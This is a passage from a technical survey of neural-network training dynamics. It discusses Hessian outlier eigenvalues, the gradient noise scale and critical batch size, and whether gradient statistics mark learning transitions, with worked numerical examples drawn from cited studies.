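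The neural tangent kernel changed rapidly until about the same time, then stayed within a narrow range of directions, a pattern Zhou and colleagues call the "cone effect". The network continued to learn inside the cone. When they replaced it with its linear approximation partway through training, final test accuracy was generally higher the later they made the switch.

An unstable optimizer could cause some of this early sensitivity. If each step doubles a displacement along one direction, a change of 10⁻⁷ grows to about 1 in 24 steps. But networks can stay near the stability limit long after the turning point, when such small changes no longer send the copies into separate valleys. So instability is probably not the whole explanation.

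### Separating learning from the step size

The evidence suggests that these are different events that often happen close together. The catapult and the height of the sharpness peak depend mainly on the learning rate, while critical periods can occur without any stability limit. The fall in the Fisher trace could reflect either confidence or a change in the network's features. Four experiments could help to separate these explanations:

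| Experiment | If the step size causes the peak | If learning causes the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Train at several constant learning rates from the same weights | Peak sharpness stays near 2/η | The peak comes at the same accuracy, even at rates too low to reach the limit |
| Cut the learning rate at the peak | Sharpness soon starts rising again | Sharpness keeps falling |
| Train on randomly assigned labels | A similar peak appears if sharpness reaches the limit | The peak disappears or moves |
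| Blur the images at different times, at several learning rates | The most sensitive period moves with the sharpness peak | The most sensitive period stays with the learning of fine detail |

The first two experiments should use squared error, so that the network's growing confidence can't lower the sharpness. Every run of the blur experiment would also need to use the same learning rate after the unblurred images return, since Pawlak's results show that this rate strongly affects recovery.

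## Where do the outlying Hessian eigenvalues come from, and do they change when features are learned?

A classifier with ten classes usually has about ten Hessian eigenvalues far above the rest. If each of these outliers corresponds to a distinction the network can make, a new outlier or a change in an existing one's eigenvector might mark a transition. Either could be more informative than sharpness, which is only the largest outlier and often stays near the optimizer's stability limit.

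### The Gauss–Newton and residual parts

Let z₁, …, z_C be the network's outputs on one example, J the table of their slopes in each parameter, and S the table of second derivatives of the loss ℓ with respect to the outputs. The Hessian is then

H = Ave[JᵀSJ] + Ave[Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ]

where Ave is the average over examples and ∇²zₖ is the Hessian of output k. The Gauss–Newton part, Ave[JᵀSJ], is the curvature that the loss would have if the outputs changed in straight lines as the parameters moved. The rest is the residual part. It depends on the slope of the loss in each output, so with squared error it vanishes once the network fits every example.

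For the usual losses, the Gauss–Newton part is the Fisher matrix from the previous section, which has no negative eigenvalues. Any negative curvature, such as that at the saddle of the two-parameter network, therefore comes from the residual part.

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, trained VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, on handwritten digits and split its Hessian into the Gauss–Newton and residual parts. Removing the Gauss–Newton part eliminated the outliers, while removing the residual part greatly shrank the bulk.

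### How class averages produce outliers

With cross-entropy loss, the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian is a weighted average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient for an example paired with one possible label. The average covers every example and every possible label, with each label weighted by the probability the model gives it for that example. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, pointed out that this average is not a covariance, because it doesn't subtract the mean gradient.

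For example, suppose 10,000 gradients share an average with squared length 0.1, and each also has a random component with squared length 0.9, spread evenly over 10,000 directions. The shared average produces one eigenvalue of about 0.1. The random components have nine times the squared length, but none of the eigenvalues they produce exceeds about 0.0004. A small component that many examples share can therefore produce an outlier.

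In a classifier, gradients share components at several levels, and Papyan assigned a group of eigenvalues to each:

| Source of the eigenvalues | Number for C classes | Number for C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient over all classes | 1 | 1 |
| Differences between class averages | C − 1 | 9 |
| Differences between assigned labels within a true class | about C(C − 1) | about 90 |
| Differences between examples with the same true class and assigned label | the bulk | nearly all the rest |

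One outlier is larger than the rest when the class averages overlap. If ten averages have the same length and the cosine between every pair is 0.3, one eigenvalue is 3.7/0.7, or about 5.3, times as large as each of the other nine. If the averages become perpendicular without changing length, all ten eigenvalues are equal. Learning to separate the classes can therefore lower the sharpness.

To test these assignments, Papyan subtracted each source from the Gauss–Newton part and checked which eigenvalues disappeared. In VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10 with 136 images per class, removing the class averages eliminated the ten largest eigenvalues, removing the label differences eliminated a separate small group, and removing the differences between examples eliminated the main bulk. The small group had a measured count of C² − 2C, or 80, because the differences among nine averages span only eight directions.

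Unexpectedly, the small group lay below the main bulk rather than above it, and it became visible only when Papyan plotted the spectrum of the matrix's logarithm. Longer training separated the small group from the bulk and more data merged them, but neither greatly changed the gap between the ten class outliers and the bulk. A standard measurement of the Hessian would therefore probably show ten outliers, not a hundred.

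The directions of the outliers are less certain than their number. *Quasi-Newton's method in the class gradient defined high-curvature subspace* (2020) matched the top ten Hessian eigenvectors of a 60,000-parameter network with its ten class gradients. The cosine was only about 0.36, though random vectors would have a cosine close to zero. Each eigenvector can mix several class gradients, and the two sets appeared to span the same ten-dimensional subspace by the end of training.

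On ImageNet, Papyan found that the average gradients first clustered by assigned label and later by true class. The shift happened around epoch 10 in VGG16 and epoch 18 in ResNet50. These timings are approximate because they come from two-dimensional plots at five epochs. There are as many labels as classes, so this kind of shift could change the outliers' directions without changing their number.

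### Class proportions and sharpness

The sizes of the outliers also depend on how many examples each class has. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived this for linear networks trained with squared error. They assumed that the inputs vary equally in all directions and that neighbouring layers are balanced, which in the two-parameter network means a = b. If an L-layer network fits its data exactly, its sharpness is

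L · s^(1/L) · α^(1 − 1/L)

where s is the inputs' mean square along any direction and α is the largest class's share of the examples. With two layers and s = 1, this is 2√α, or about 0.63 for ten equal classes and 1.41 if one class has half the examples. With α = 1 it gives 2, the sharpness of the two-parameter network at a = b = 1.

When Singh and colleagues trained on raw inputs, which vary much more in some directions than in others, sharpness no longer had a consistent relationship with the largest class's share. Sharpness still rose with class imbalance under standard random starting weights, which don't meet the assumption of balanced layers, and a network with tanh neurons behaved similarly.

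A dataset with one dominant class should be easy to learn, so this result seems to conflict with Cohen and colleagues' finding that sharpening is weaker on easy tasks. Class proportions normally stay fixed during a run, so they cannot cause a transition by themselves. But if the training data change partway, as they did in OLMo-2's mid-training, the outliers can change before the network has learned anything new.

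### What replaces classes in a language model?

In next-token prediction, each token in the vocabulary is a class. This fits the finding of Meterez and colleagues that a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens often had about that many large eigenvalues. But the matching counts don't show that each eigenvalue corresponds to a token. Subtracting the average gradients for each token, as Papyan did for classes, would be a better test.

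Papyan's smaller eigenvalues would be hard to separate from the bulk at this scale. With 8,192 classes, there would be C(C − 1) of them, or about 67 million, which is nearly half of all the eigenvalues in a model with 150 million parameters.

Token frequency might affect the sizes of the outliers in language models. In the balanced two-layer linear network, the eigenvalues have the form √αᵢ + √αⱼ when s = 1, where αᵢ is the share of class i. With tokens as the classes, the most common tokens would produce the largest eigenvalues. This is only a guess, because language models are nonlinear, use cross-entropy, and probably have inputs that vary very unequally, and the formula failed for images when the inputs varied that way.

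Granziol and Juarev estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, the largest model with a published spectrum. They used 64-token passages of Wikipedia text and ten Lanczos steps, which produce at most ten eigenvalue estimates. That is too few to count outliers for a whole vocabulary, so the result cannot settle the question. Granziol and Juarev took the very large negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model had not memorized this text, but called the result only indicative because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data.

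Outliers might also correspond to clusters of similar contexts. In the small classifiers of Sagun and colleagues, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters in the data, but the clusters and the labels coincided. A task with more clusters than labels can test whether the number of outliers matches the number of clusters or the number of labels.

### Outliers that appear during training

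Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2023) studied such a task in *Spectral alignment of stochastic gradient descent for high-dimensional classification tasks*. The data form four clusters at the corners of a square, with one label for each diagonally opposite pair, so no single-layer network can solve the task.

They proved that when a two-layer network learns the task, the part of the Hessian for its second layer has four outliers. In a wide network, these are absent at the start and separate from the bulk during training. SGD sometimes settles on a poor solution with fewer than four outliers. In this task, the number of outliers therefore reflects how much of the hidden structure the network has learned, although the number of labels never changes.

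But the number of outliers isn't always informative. Ben Arous and colleagues also analysed a single-layer classifier for k clusters, each with its own label. If the clusters are distinct enough, the k outliers for each class's weights exist before the network has learned anything. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, the outlier for the class's own cluster then separates from the other k − 1. The direction of the largest outlier becomes specific to the class, but the number of outliers stays the same.

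Noise can also prevent outliers from appearing. In a related family of models, *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* (2025) derives a critical signal-to-noise ratio below which the Hessian has none above the bulk.

### A negative outlier for a hard feature

A network that is about to learn a feature may have an outlier at the other end of the spectrum. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, studied data with d normally distributed inputs, where the answer depends on only a few hidden directions. They trained the first layer of a two-layer network with full-batch gradient descent on n examples.

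They call a hidden direction hard if the input's average position along it is the same whatever the answer and the input's position along the other hidden directions. For example, suppose the answer is y = z², where z is the input's position along one hidden direction. An answer of 4 means z is either 2 or −2, which average to zero. The network begins to learn easy directions within a fixed number of steps, however large d is, but it remains uncorrelated with hard ones.

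The Hessian can still contain information about a hard direction. One example is a neuron that outputs half the square of its weighted input, with all weights at zero and squared error as the loss. With unlimited data, its Hessian is the average of −yxxᵀ over inputs x, with eigenvalue −3 along the hidden direction and −1 along every other. With few examples per input dimension, sampling noise spreads the −1 eigenvalues into a wide band that can hide the −3. Montanari and Wang limit the influence of large errors in their loss, because a few extreme examples could otherwise stretch this band arbitrarily far.

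They proved that when n/d is above a computable threshold, a negative eigenvalue separates from the lower edge of the bulk, and its eigenvector is partly aligned with the hard direction. Below the threshold, none of the lowest eigenvectors is aligned with that direction. The proof takes n and d to infinity with their ratio fixed, then lets the number of steps grow. It covers networks with a single neuron and networks whose width becomes large after n and d do. In the wide case, the eigenvalue comes from the residual part of the Hessian, whereas the class outliers come from the Gauss–Newton part.

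For y = z², Montanari and Wang computed how many examples per input dimension a single neuron needs for the outlier to exist:

| Stage of training | GeLU neuron | Roughly quadratic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.35 | 2.0 |
| After ten steps | 5.85 | 3.2 |
| Long run | 6.05 | 3.6 |

In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 input dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the share of runs that found the hidden direction rose sharply near the long-run thresholds. The best known method for this problem needs just 0.5 examples per dimension, so the Hessian outlier shows only what this training procedure can learn from the data.

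The theorem covers how the outlier appears, but the claim that it then drives learning rests on a heuristic argument and these simulations. They calculate that a GeLU neuron with five examples per dimension has an informative outlier at the start and loses it within ten steps, as the neuron begins to overfit. A neuron trained at this ratio never learned the direction, so the initial outlier would have been a false sign of learning.

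With more than about six examples per dimension, the outlier should be present from the start until the neuron learns the direction. Its presence therefore doesn't show when the transition will come. Its depth may be more useful, because the gap between the outlier and the bulk grows with the number of examples per dimension. In runs with 5,000 dimensions, the neuron learned the direction after about 300 steps with ten examples per dimension and about 100 steps with 15.

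### Do the top directions stay the same?

Following a direction is useful only if it stays fairly stable between transitions. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) tracked the subspace spanned by the top k Hessian eigenvectors in image classifiers with k classes. After about 100 steps, this subspace changed little, while the subspace of the next k eigenvectors kept changing. With ten classes, stability began to fall when the subspace included a tenth eigenvector, so the stable subspace may have only k − 1 dimensions. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the stable subspace.

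They also found that the gradient soon lay almost entirely within the top subspace, and suggested that learning might happen there. As a measure that takes less computation, they used the cosine between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. This cosine would be about 0.87 if g were a random vector in a typical top subspace. It averaged about 0.96 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.86 when the labels were random. The gradient concentrates in this subspace even when there is no general rule to learn, so the concentration is a poor sign of a transition.

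Later experiments also contradict the idea that learning happens in the top subspace. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) trains networks normally, then restricts each update to directions either inside or outside that subspace. Training only inside it stops the loss from falling, while training only outside it works as well as ordinary SGD. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the part of each update inside the top subspace barely changes training speed, while scaling the rest changes it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same difference between the two parts when several workers train separate copies of a network and periodically average them.

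The loss ½(100x² + y²) shows how this can happen. If mini-batch noise keeps x near 0.05 while y is still 1, the gradient is about (5, 1), so 96% of its squared length lies in the sharp direction, x. But x contributes only 0.125 to the loss, and updates restricted to x can't reduce the 0.5 that comes from y. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the step sizes at which each kind of restricted update lowers the expected loss, which reconciles the two sets of findings.

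The sharp directions still matter for stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* reports that the loss often diverges at larger learning rates when these directions are removed from the updates at the start of training.

The optimizer also affects how far individual eigenvectors turn. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) followed the top eigenvector in small image classifiers over 100,000 steps. It partly settled under SGD but kept turning under Adam, until it was almost as different from its earlier direction as the top eigenvectors of two randomly initialized networks are from each other.

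Under Adam, the eigenvector also became concentrated on about ten of the network's roughly 90,000 parameters, while under SGD it spread out over many. This is possibly because Adam takes small steps in parameters with large gradients, so it can tolerate high curvature there. Marjankowska and colleagues found the same contrast at most batch sizes and learning rates, but not with full batches. Some of the turning may be only a reordering, because two eigenvectors swap ranks when their eigenvalues cross, even if the subspace they span stays the same.

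### Number, direction or size?

The size of the largest outlier is the weakest marker of the three because it depends on the learning rate, the class proportions and the overlap between class averages, as well as on what the network has learned. The number of outliers is a better marker in small networks where a clear gap separates them from the bulk, as in the four-cluster task. In a language model, the boundary between thousands of outliers and a long tail is partly arbitrary, and rescaling one layer against another can move eigenvalues across it without changing the network's function.

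The directions of the outlying eigenvectors are the most promising marker of feature learning, because they can change while the number of outliers stays fixed. A negative outlier's eigenvector can also point towards a feature that the network hasn't learned yet, so the lower end of the spectrum is as important to examine as the top. It is best to compare whole subspaces, not single eigenvectors, and to use the rescaled Hessian for networks trained with Adam.

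Sahasrabudhe's transformer would be a good test, since its Hessian had a weak negative eigenvalue on the loss plateau and a separate measure showed when the model began to use the selector. One could move the parameters slightly in both directions along that eigenvalue's eigenvector and check whether either change makes the model rely more on the selector. Random directions and the top positive eigenvectors would serve as controls.

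## Do gradient norm and gradient noise scale shift at transitions?

Tracking the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues takes many extra gradient computations at every checkpoint. The gradient norm requires almost no extra computation, and researchers already log it at every step in many training runs. The gradient noise scale, which compares the spread of per-example gradients with their mean, requires only a little more. If either statistic changed abruptly at a transition, researchers could date the transition to within a few steps, even in a very large model.

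### Deriving the noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the noise scale by asking how far a single step can lower the loss. Let g be the gradient over all the data, H the Hessian and C the covariance of the per-example gradients. After a step with learning rate η along the gradient of a random batch of B examples, the expected loss is approximately

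L − η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + tr(HC)/B)

The term in η is the improvement from moving downhill. The term gᵀHg is the penalty for curvature along the true gradient, and tr(HC)/B is the penalty for curvature along the batch's random error. With the best learning rate for this step, the loss falls by a fraction 1/(1 + N/B) of what the exact gradient would achieve, where

N = tr(HC) / gᵀHg

is the noise scale. If N is 400, a batch of 100 examples achieves 20% of the maximum, a batch of 400 achieves 50%, and a batch of 1,600 achieves 80%. Batches much larger than the noise scale therefore add computation but little progress.

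The derivation holds only if gᵀHg is positive. As a network accelerates away from a saddle, the loss curves downwards along the gradient, so gᵀHg is negative and the quadratic approximation has no best step. The full noise scale therefore stops being meaningful on the kind of plateau where one might want to use it.

In practice, researchers use a simpler form that leaves out the Hessian:

N ≈ tr(C) / ‖g‖²

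For the two example gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1) from the first section, the total variance is 4 and the squared norm of the mean is 2, so the simple form of the noise scale is 2. The simple and full forms are equal if the loss has the same curvature in every direction, an assumption McCandlish and colleagues call unrealistic. Suppose the curvatures along two directions are 100 and 1, the mean gradient is (0.1, 1), and each component has variance 1. The simple form is then about 2 and the full form about 50. McCandlish and colleagues usually found that the two forms differed by a much smaller, roughly constant factor. The rest of this section uses the simple form.

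### Estimating it from two batch sizes

Neither tr(C) nor ‖g‖² is directly visible during training, but the squared norm of a batch's gradient contains both. On average it equals ‖g‖² + tr(C)/B. Measuring it at a small batch size B₁ and a large one B₂ gives two equations, with the solution

‖g‖² ≈ (B₂‖g₂‖² − B₁‖g₁‖²) / (B₂ − B₁)

tr(C) ≈ (‖g₁‖² − ‖g₂‖²) / (1/B₁ − 1/B₂)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two batches. Suppose eight GPUs process 32 examples each. The average squared norm is 0.135 on a single GPU, and 0.025625 after the GPUs combine their gradients into one for all 256 examples. Then:

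- ‖g‖² = (256 × 0.025625 − 32 × 0.135) / 224 = 0.01
- tr(C) = (0.135 − 0.025625) / (1/32 − 1/256) = 4
- N = 4 / 0.01 = 400

Training on several GPUs already produces both gradients, so the estimate takes almost no extra compute. But it is noisy, because ‖g‖² is calculated as a small difference between larger numbers. The estimated noise scale would be about 300 if the squared norm for the large batch came out 10% too high, and about 580 if it came out 10% too low.

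Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, found that setting B₁ to a single example always gives the lowest error for a given amount of data, and that the size of B₂ makes no difference. They wrote a GPU program that collects per-example gradient norms in a transformer's normalization layers without slowing training. The total noise scale was about 1.4 times the value from those layers.

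Researchers also smooth ‖g‖² and tr(C) over many measurements before taking their ratio. A moving average that keeps 99.5% of its old value at each update covers roughly the last 200 measurements. It would make a sudden jump look like a slow, delayed rise.

### Loss, learning rate and the noise scale

The largest public collection of measurements comes from Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*. They recorded the noise scale over 433 training runs with models of 11 million to 1 billion parameters:

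| Task | Runs | Highest noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 180 | tens of thousands of images |
| Language modelling (20 billion tokens of web text) | 178 | about a million tokens |
| Image generation by diffusion (ImageNet) | 75 | hundreds of images |

At the same training loss, models of different sizes had roughly the same noise scale. Larger models ended with higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. McCandlish and colleagues had found the same in earlier language models. They attributed the rise to the mean gradient shrinking as the loss falls while the variance stays about the same. In one of their language models, the noise scale was about 1,000 tokens early on but averaged 150,000 over the run. A large rise is therefore normal and doesn't by itself indicate a transition.

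The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. For one language model in OpenGNS, learning rates 8 and 16 times the baseline changed the noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. Well-tuned runs still followed similar curves, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16. Most settings in OpenGNS used only one random seed, but when Aach and colleagues repeated the image-classification runs with a second seed, the noise scale was almost identical.

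McCandlish and colleagues explained the effect of the learning rate with a training "temperature", roughly the learning rate η divided by the batch size B. At a high temperature, random errors keep the parameters partway up the sides of the valley, where the mean gradient is large. At a low temperature, the parameters settle closer to the bottom, so the mean gradient shrinks while the gradient variance hardly changes. For a one-dimensional loss ½cx², the noise scale settles at about 2B/(ηc) when ηc is small.

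They tested this by briefly lowering the temperature 16-fold while training an image classifier and a language model. The noise scale rose 16-fold, then returned to about its earlier value when they restored the settings. On a plot, this rise would look like a sharp transition, although only the settings had changed. When Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment on a transformer with 111 million parameters, changing the learning rate had the predicted effect, but changing the batch size did not. The temperature theory is therefore not reliable enough to correct a noise-scale curve for a change in batch size.

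### Critical batch size

The critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches start to waste data. McCandlish and colleagues defined it from the number of steps S and examples E that a run needs to reach a given loss. Their runs fitted the curve

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and E_min are the smallest possible numbers. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and a run at that batch size needs twice the minimum of both. The noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten, over tasks whose critical batch sizes ranged from 20 to millions.

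In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size more directly in the open language models OLMo 1B and 7B. They trained several copies of each checkpoint in a series for 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes, then looked for the largest batch size that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This size was close to zero at the start, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. They used this result to train a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the batch size at 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. The model reached a slightly lower loss than a run with a constant small batch, in 43% fewer steps.

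The noise scale did badly in the same models. It was several orders of magnitude below the measured critical batch size, and in the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend. Aach and colleagues also found that it was too low for language models and diffusion models, though by much less, and too high for image classifiers. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions:

| | Aach and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues |
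|---|---|---|
| Start of each run | Random weights | A saved checkpoint |
| Held fixed | The loss to reach | 2 billion tokens of training |
| Learning rate | Best of those tried | Scaled with the square root of the batch size |
| Largest acceptable batch | Needs 20% more examples than the smallest batch | Ends within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size |

On McCandlish and colleagues' curve, a 20% overhead occurs at a fifth of their critical batch size, so the choice of threshold can change the estimate fivefold. Merrill and colleagues use a fixed token budget, which becomes very lenient late in training. If the loss falls by only 0.005 over 2 billion tokens, a batch size too large to make any progress would still pass. Aach and colleagues therefore consider this measure closer to the largest batch size that doesn't break training.

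The learning-rate rule is another source of error, because a poorly matched learning rate could make a large batch look worse than it is. In *Supercharging Olmo-core*, a report on training sparse language models, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that square-root scaling needed a small correction.

For detecting transitions, the trend in the noise scale matters much more than its absolute size. The mismatch in the 7B model means that we can't infer a change in the most useful batch size from a change in the noise scale. Direct measurements of the critical batch size are too coarse to date a short transition, because each one requires 2 billion tokens of further training.

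### What else changes the gradient norm?

Training software logs the gradient norm of a batch, which includes the random error. In the worked example, the true norm is 0.1, but the logged norm would be 0.37 with 32 examples and 0.16 with 256. The random error makes up 93% of the squared norm for the smaller batch and 61% for the larger one. Switching from 32 examples to 256 would more than halve the logged norm without any change in the network.

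Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, so if one directly follows a layer of weights, doubling those weights leaves the output unchanged and halves their gradient. Shrinking the weights therefore raises the gradient norm. Weight decay shrinks them at every step, and its strength relative to the gradient steps depends on the learning rate.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, showed how this produces a late rise. In such a layer, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights w, so each gradient step lengthens them slightly, adding η²‖g‖² to their squared length. Weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two balance when

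‖g‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2λ/η)

If the learning rate falls to 1% of its peak, the ratio at which they balance grows tenfold. The actual ratio lags behind near the end, because small steps also slow its approach to balance. When Defazio trained an image classifier at a constant learning rate, the ratio in each normalized layer quickly settled near the predicted value.

The gradient norm of a language model with 120 million parameters more than doubled towards the end of training on 200 billion tokens. A run of 10 billion tokens is too short to show this rise. Defazio reduced the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, which removed most of the rise and also lowered the loss. In the image classifier, the same correction removed the steep rise at the end but not a slow upward drift that began earlier and remains unexplained.

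Weight decay can have a similar effect in other training methods. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) studies a method that replaces the usual learning-rate schedule with parameter averaging. The gradient norm more than doubled during training with a weight decay of 0.05, but was steadier with 0.002.

Not every long run shows the late rise. In *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the training of an open language model, the gradient norm drifted upwards, peaked about halfway through and then fell. It also had many brief spikes, mostly in the first half of training, when loss spikes were most common too.

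### Plotting the two parts separately

The noise scale is a ratio, so it can stay constant while both of its parts change greatly. The two-parameter network shows this if its target varies between examples, with mean 1 and variance 1. With a = b, the squared mean gradient is 2a²(1 − a²)² and the total variance is 2a²:

| a = b | Loss above its minimum | Squared mean gradient | Total variance | Noise scale |
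|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| 0.577 | 0.222 | 0.296 | 0.667 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 1.62 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 1.96 | 2,500 |

On the plateau, both parts of the noise scale grow about a hundredfold, but their ratio barely changes. A logarithmic plot of either part, but not of their ratio, would therefore give warning that the network was leaving the saddle. Most of the rise in the noise scale comes after the transition, as the mean gradient vanishes near the minimum.

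In this example, the noise scale equals 1 divided by twice the loss above its minimum, so it gives no information beyond the loss curve. Real networks don't follow such a simple formula, but the OpenGNS results suggest that their noise scale depends on loss in a similar way. A sudden drop in loss should therefore raise the noise scale, whatever caused the drop. A departure from the usual relationship between noise scale and loss, at a constant learning rate and batch size, would be a better candidate for a sign of a transition than a rise in noise scale alone.

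Plotting the two parts separately also helps to identify false signs of a transition. After a cut in the learning rate, the mean gradient shrinks and the variance stays nearly constant. If the weights in normalized layers shrink by half, both parts become four times as large, which looks like the growth on the plateau, so the plot should also include the size of the weights. The logged gradient norm is a poor substitute for either part because it mixes the two in proportions that depend on the batch size.

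### Is there a step at a known transition?

No study appears to have shown a step in gradient norm or noise scale at a transition whose timing it established independently. The closest negative result comes from the critical-period experiments of Achille and colleagues, where neither the norm nor the variance of the gradient showed a clear trend.

Induction-head formation would be the obvious transition to check for shifts in gradient norm and noise scale. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) lists the changes that accompany it between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, including an abrupt turn in the pattern of per-token losses, but does not list either gradient statistic.

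Merrill and colleagues measured the noise scale too infrequently to fill this gap. They measured it at initialization and next at step 10,000, which is about 21 billion tokens for the 1B model at its default batch size. Induction heads probably formed between these two measurements.

The closest positive evidence concerns a different gradient statistic. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) studied bursts of gradient activity, called avalanches, in networks of eight sizes. Wang estimated an effective dimension D from how the bursts scaled with network size, and found that D rose from below 1 to above 1 as the networks learned XOR, a function of two binary inputs. Wang used all four possible inputs for both training and testing, so the experiment shows a sudden improvement in learning rather than delayed generalization.

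A companion study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), adds transformers that learn modular addition, where grokking has its usual delay. About 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy rose, D distinguished runs that grokked from runs that didn't. Because it includes runs that failed to grok, this evidence is stronger than most evidence for gradient statistics. But D crossed 1 in opposite directions on the two tasks, so someone monitoring a new task wouldn't know which direction to expect. The result also doesn't show that the gradient norm or noise scale changes at the same time.

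The language-model runs in OpenGNS would be a good starting point for a direct test. They last 20 billion tokens, and the learning rate stops rising after the first billion, before the period in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Aach and colleagues measured ‖g‖² and tr(C) every few steps and published them separately. Their data don't include a measure of induction heads, so someone would have to redo a few runs and regularly test the models on repeated random sequences.

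A one-layer model would be a useful control, because induction heads normally need two layers. Repeating the runs at several learning rates would show whether any abrupt change in ‖g‖² or tr(C) shifts in time with the formation of the heads. It would also help to compute both quantities separately on the repeated sequences and on ordinary text. The small transformers of Gopalani and Hu would allow a similar test on a loss plateau. If ‖g‖² or tr(C) grew along with attention to the right positions, it could give early warning even if the noise scale stayed flat.

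## Does a fall in gradient signal-to-noise separate fitting from compression?

The noise scale normally rises as the loss falls, which means the mean gradient shrinks relative to its random variation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that this shift marks the point when a network stops fitting its labels and starts discarding information about its inputs. If so, a statistic that needs little extra computation would reveal a transition while the loss curve is nearly flat.

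### Drift and diffusion

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a layer receives one of 4,096 equally likely inputs. If it responds differently to each, its activity contains 12 bits of information about the input, because 2¹² = 4,096. If it responds one way to half of the inputs and another way to the rest, its activity contains 1 bit.

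Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a task of exactly this size. Each input was a pattern of 12 points on a sphere, each on or off, and the network had to assign it one of two labels. The patterns form 64 groups, and the labelling rule treats all patterns within a group alike, so a layer could discard at least 6 of the 12 bits without losing anything relevant to the label. The network had up to seven layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, with tanh neurons, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To compute mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded, for each input, the combination of bins that a layer's outputs fell into.

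Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of a network with SGD, usually on 85% of the patterns. For the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, the layers lost information about the input, which the two researchers called compression.

They also compared the mean gradient in each layer with its standard deviation across mini-batches. In what they called the drift phase, the mean was much larger, so the weights moved steadily in one direction. After about epoch 350, in what they called the diffusion phase, the standard deviation was much larger and the weights moved almost at random. The switch came at about the time compression started. They proposed that the random movement makes the weights as disordered as a low training error allows, and that this disorder erases irrelevant details of the input.

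This theory combines three claims that need separate evidence: the ratio falls, the representations compress, and the noisy gradients cause the compression.

### Why the ratio falls

The ratio is closely related to the noise scale N from the previous section. For a layer with mean gradient g and per-example covariance C, batches of B examples give

‖g‖ / √(tr(C)/B) = √(B/N)

The ratio uses the standard deviation and the noise scale N uses the variance, so a hundredfold rise in N lowers the ratio only tenfold. The boundary between the phases also depends on the batch size. If N is 400, the ratio is 2 for batches of 1,600 and ½ for batches of 100, so the same network would be in the drift phase with the larger batches and in the diffusion phase with the smaller ones.

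In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that the gradient signal-to-noise ratio fell in every setting they examined, including networks that didn't compress. One of these was a linear network with a single hidden neuron, trained on 100 examples with noisy targets. Its hidden weight grew during training, so the neuron couldn't have been losing information about the input.

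When no setting of the parameters fits every example, the gradient signal-to-noise ratio falls because the mean gradient is zero at the minimum, while the gradients of individual examples still point in different directions. In the two-parameter network with varying targets, most of this fall comes after the transition, as does most of the rise in the noise scale.

At a minimum that fits every example exactly, the individual gradients vanish too, so the ratio doesn't have to fall. Suppose a network with parameters u and v outputs 3u + v on one example and 3u − v on another, and both targets are 0. With a loss of half the squared error, the gradients depend on which parameter is wrong:

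| Error | Gradients of the two examples | Ratio for single examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only in u | (9u, 3u) and (9u, −3u) | 3 |
| Only in v | (3v, v) and (−3v, v) | ⅓ |

The loss curves nine times as steeply along u, so gradient descent with a small learning rate corrects u first. If both parameters start at 1, the ratio falls from about 2 to ⅓ and stays there, however small the error becomes. If v starts at 0, the ratio stays at 3. The ratio therefore often, but not always, falls near such a minimum, because the flatter directions converge last.

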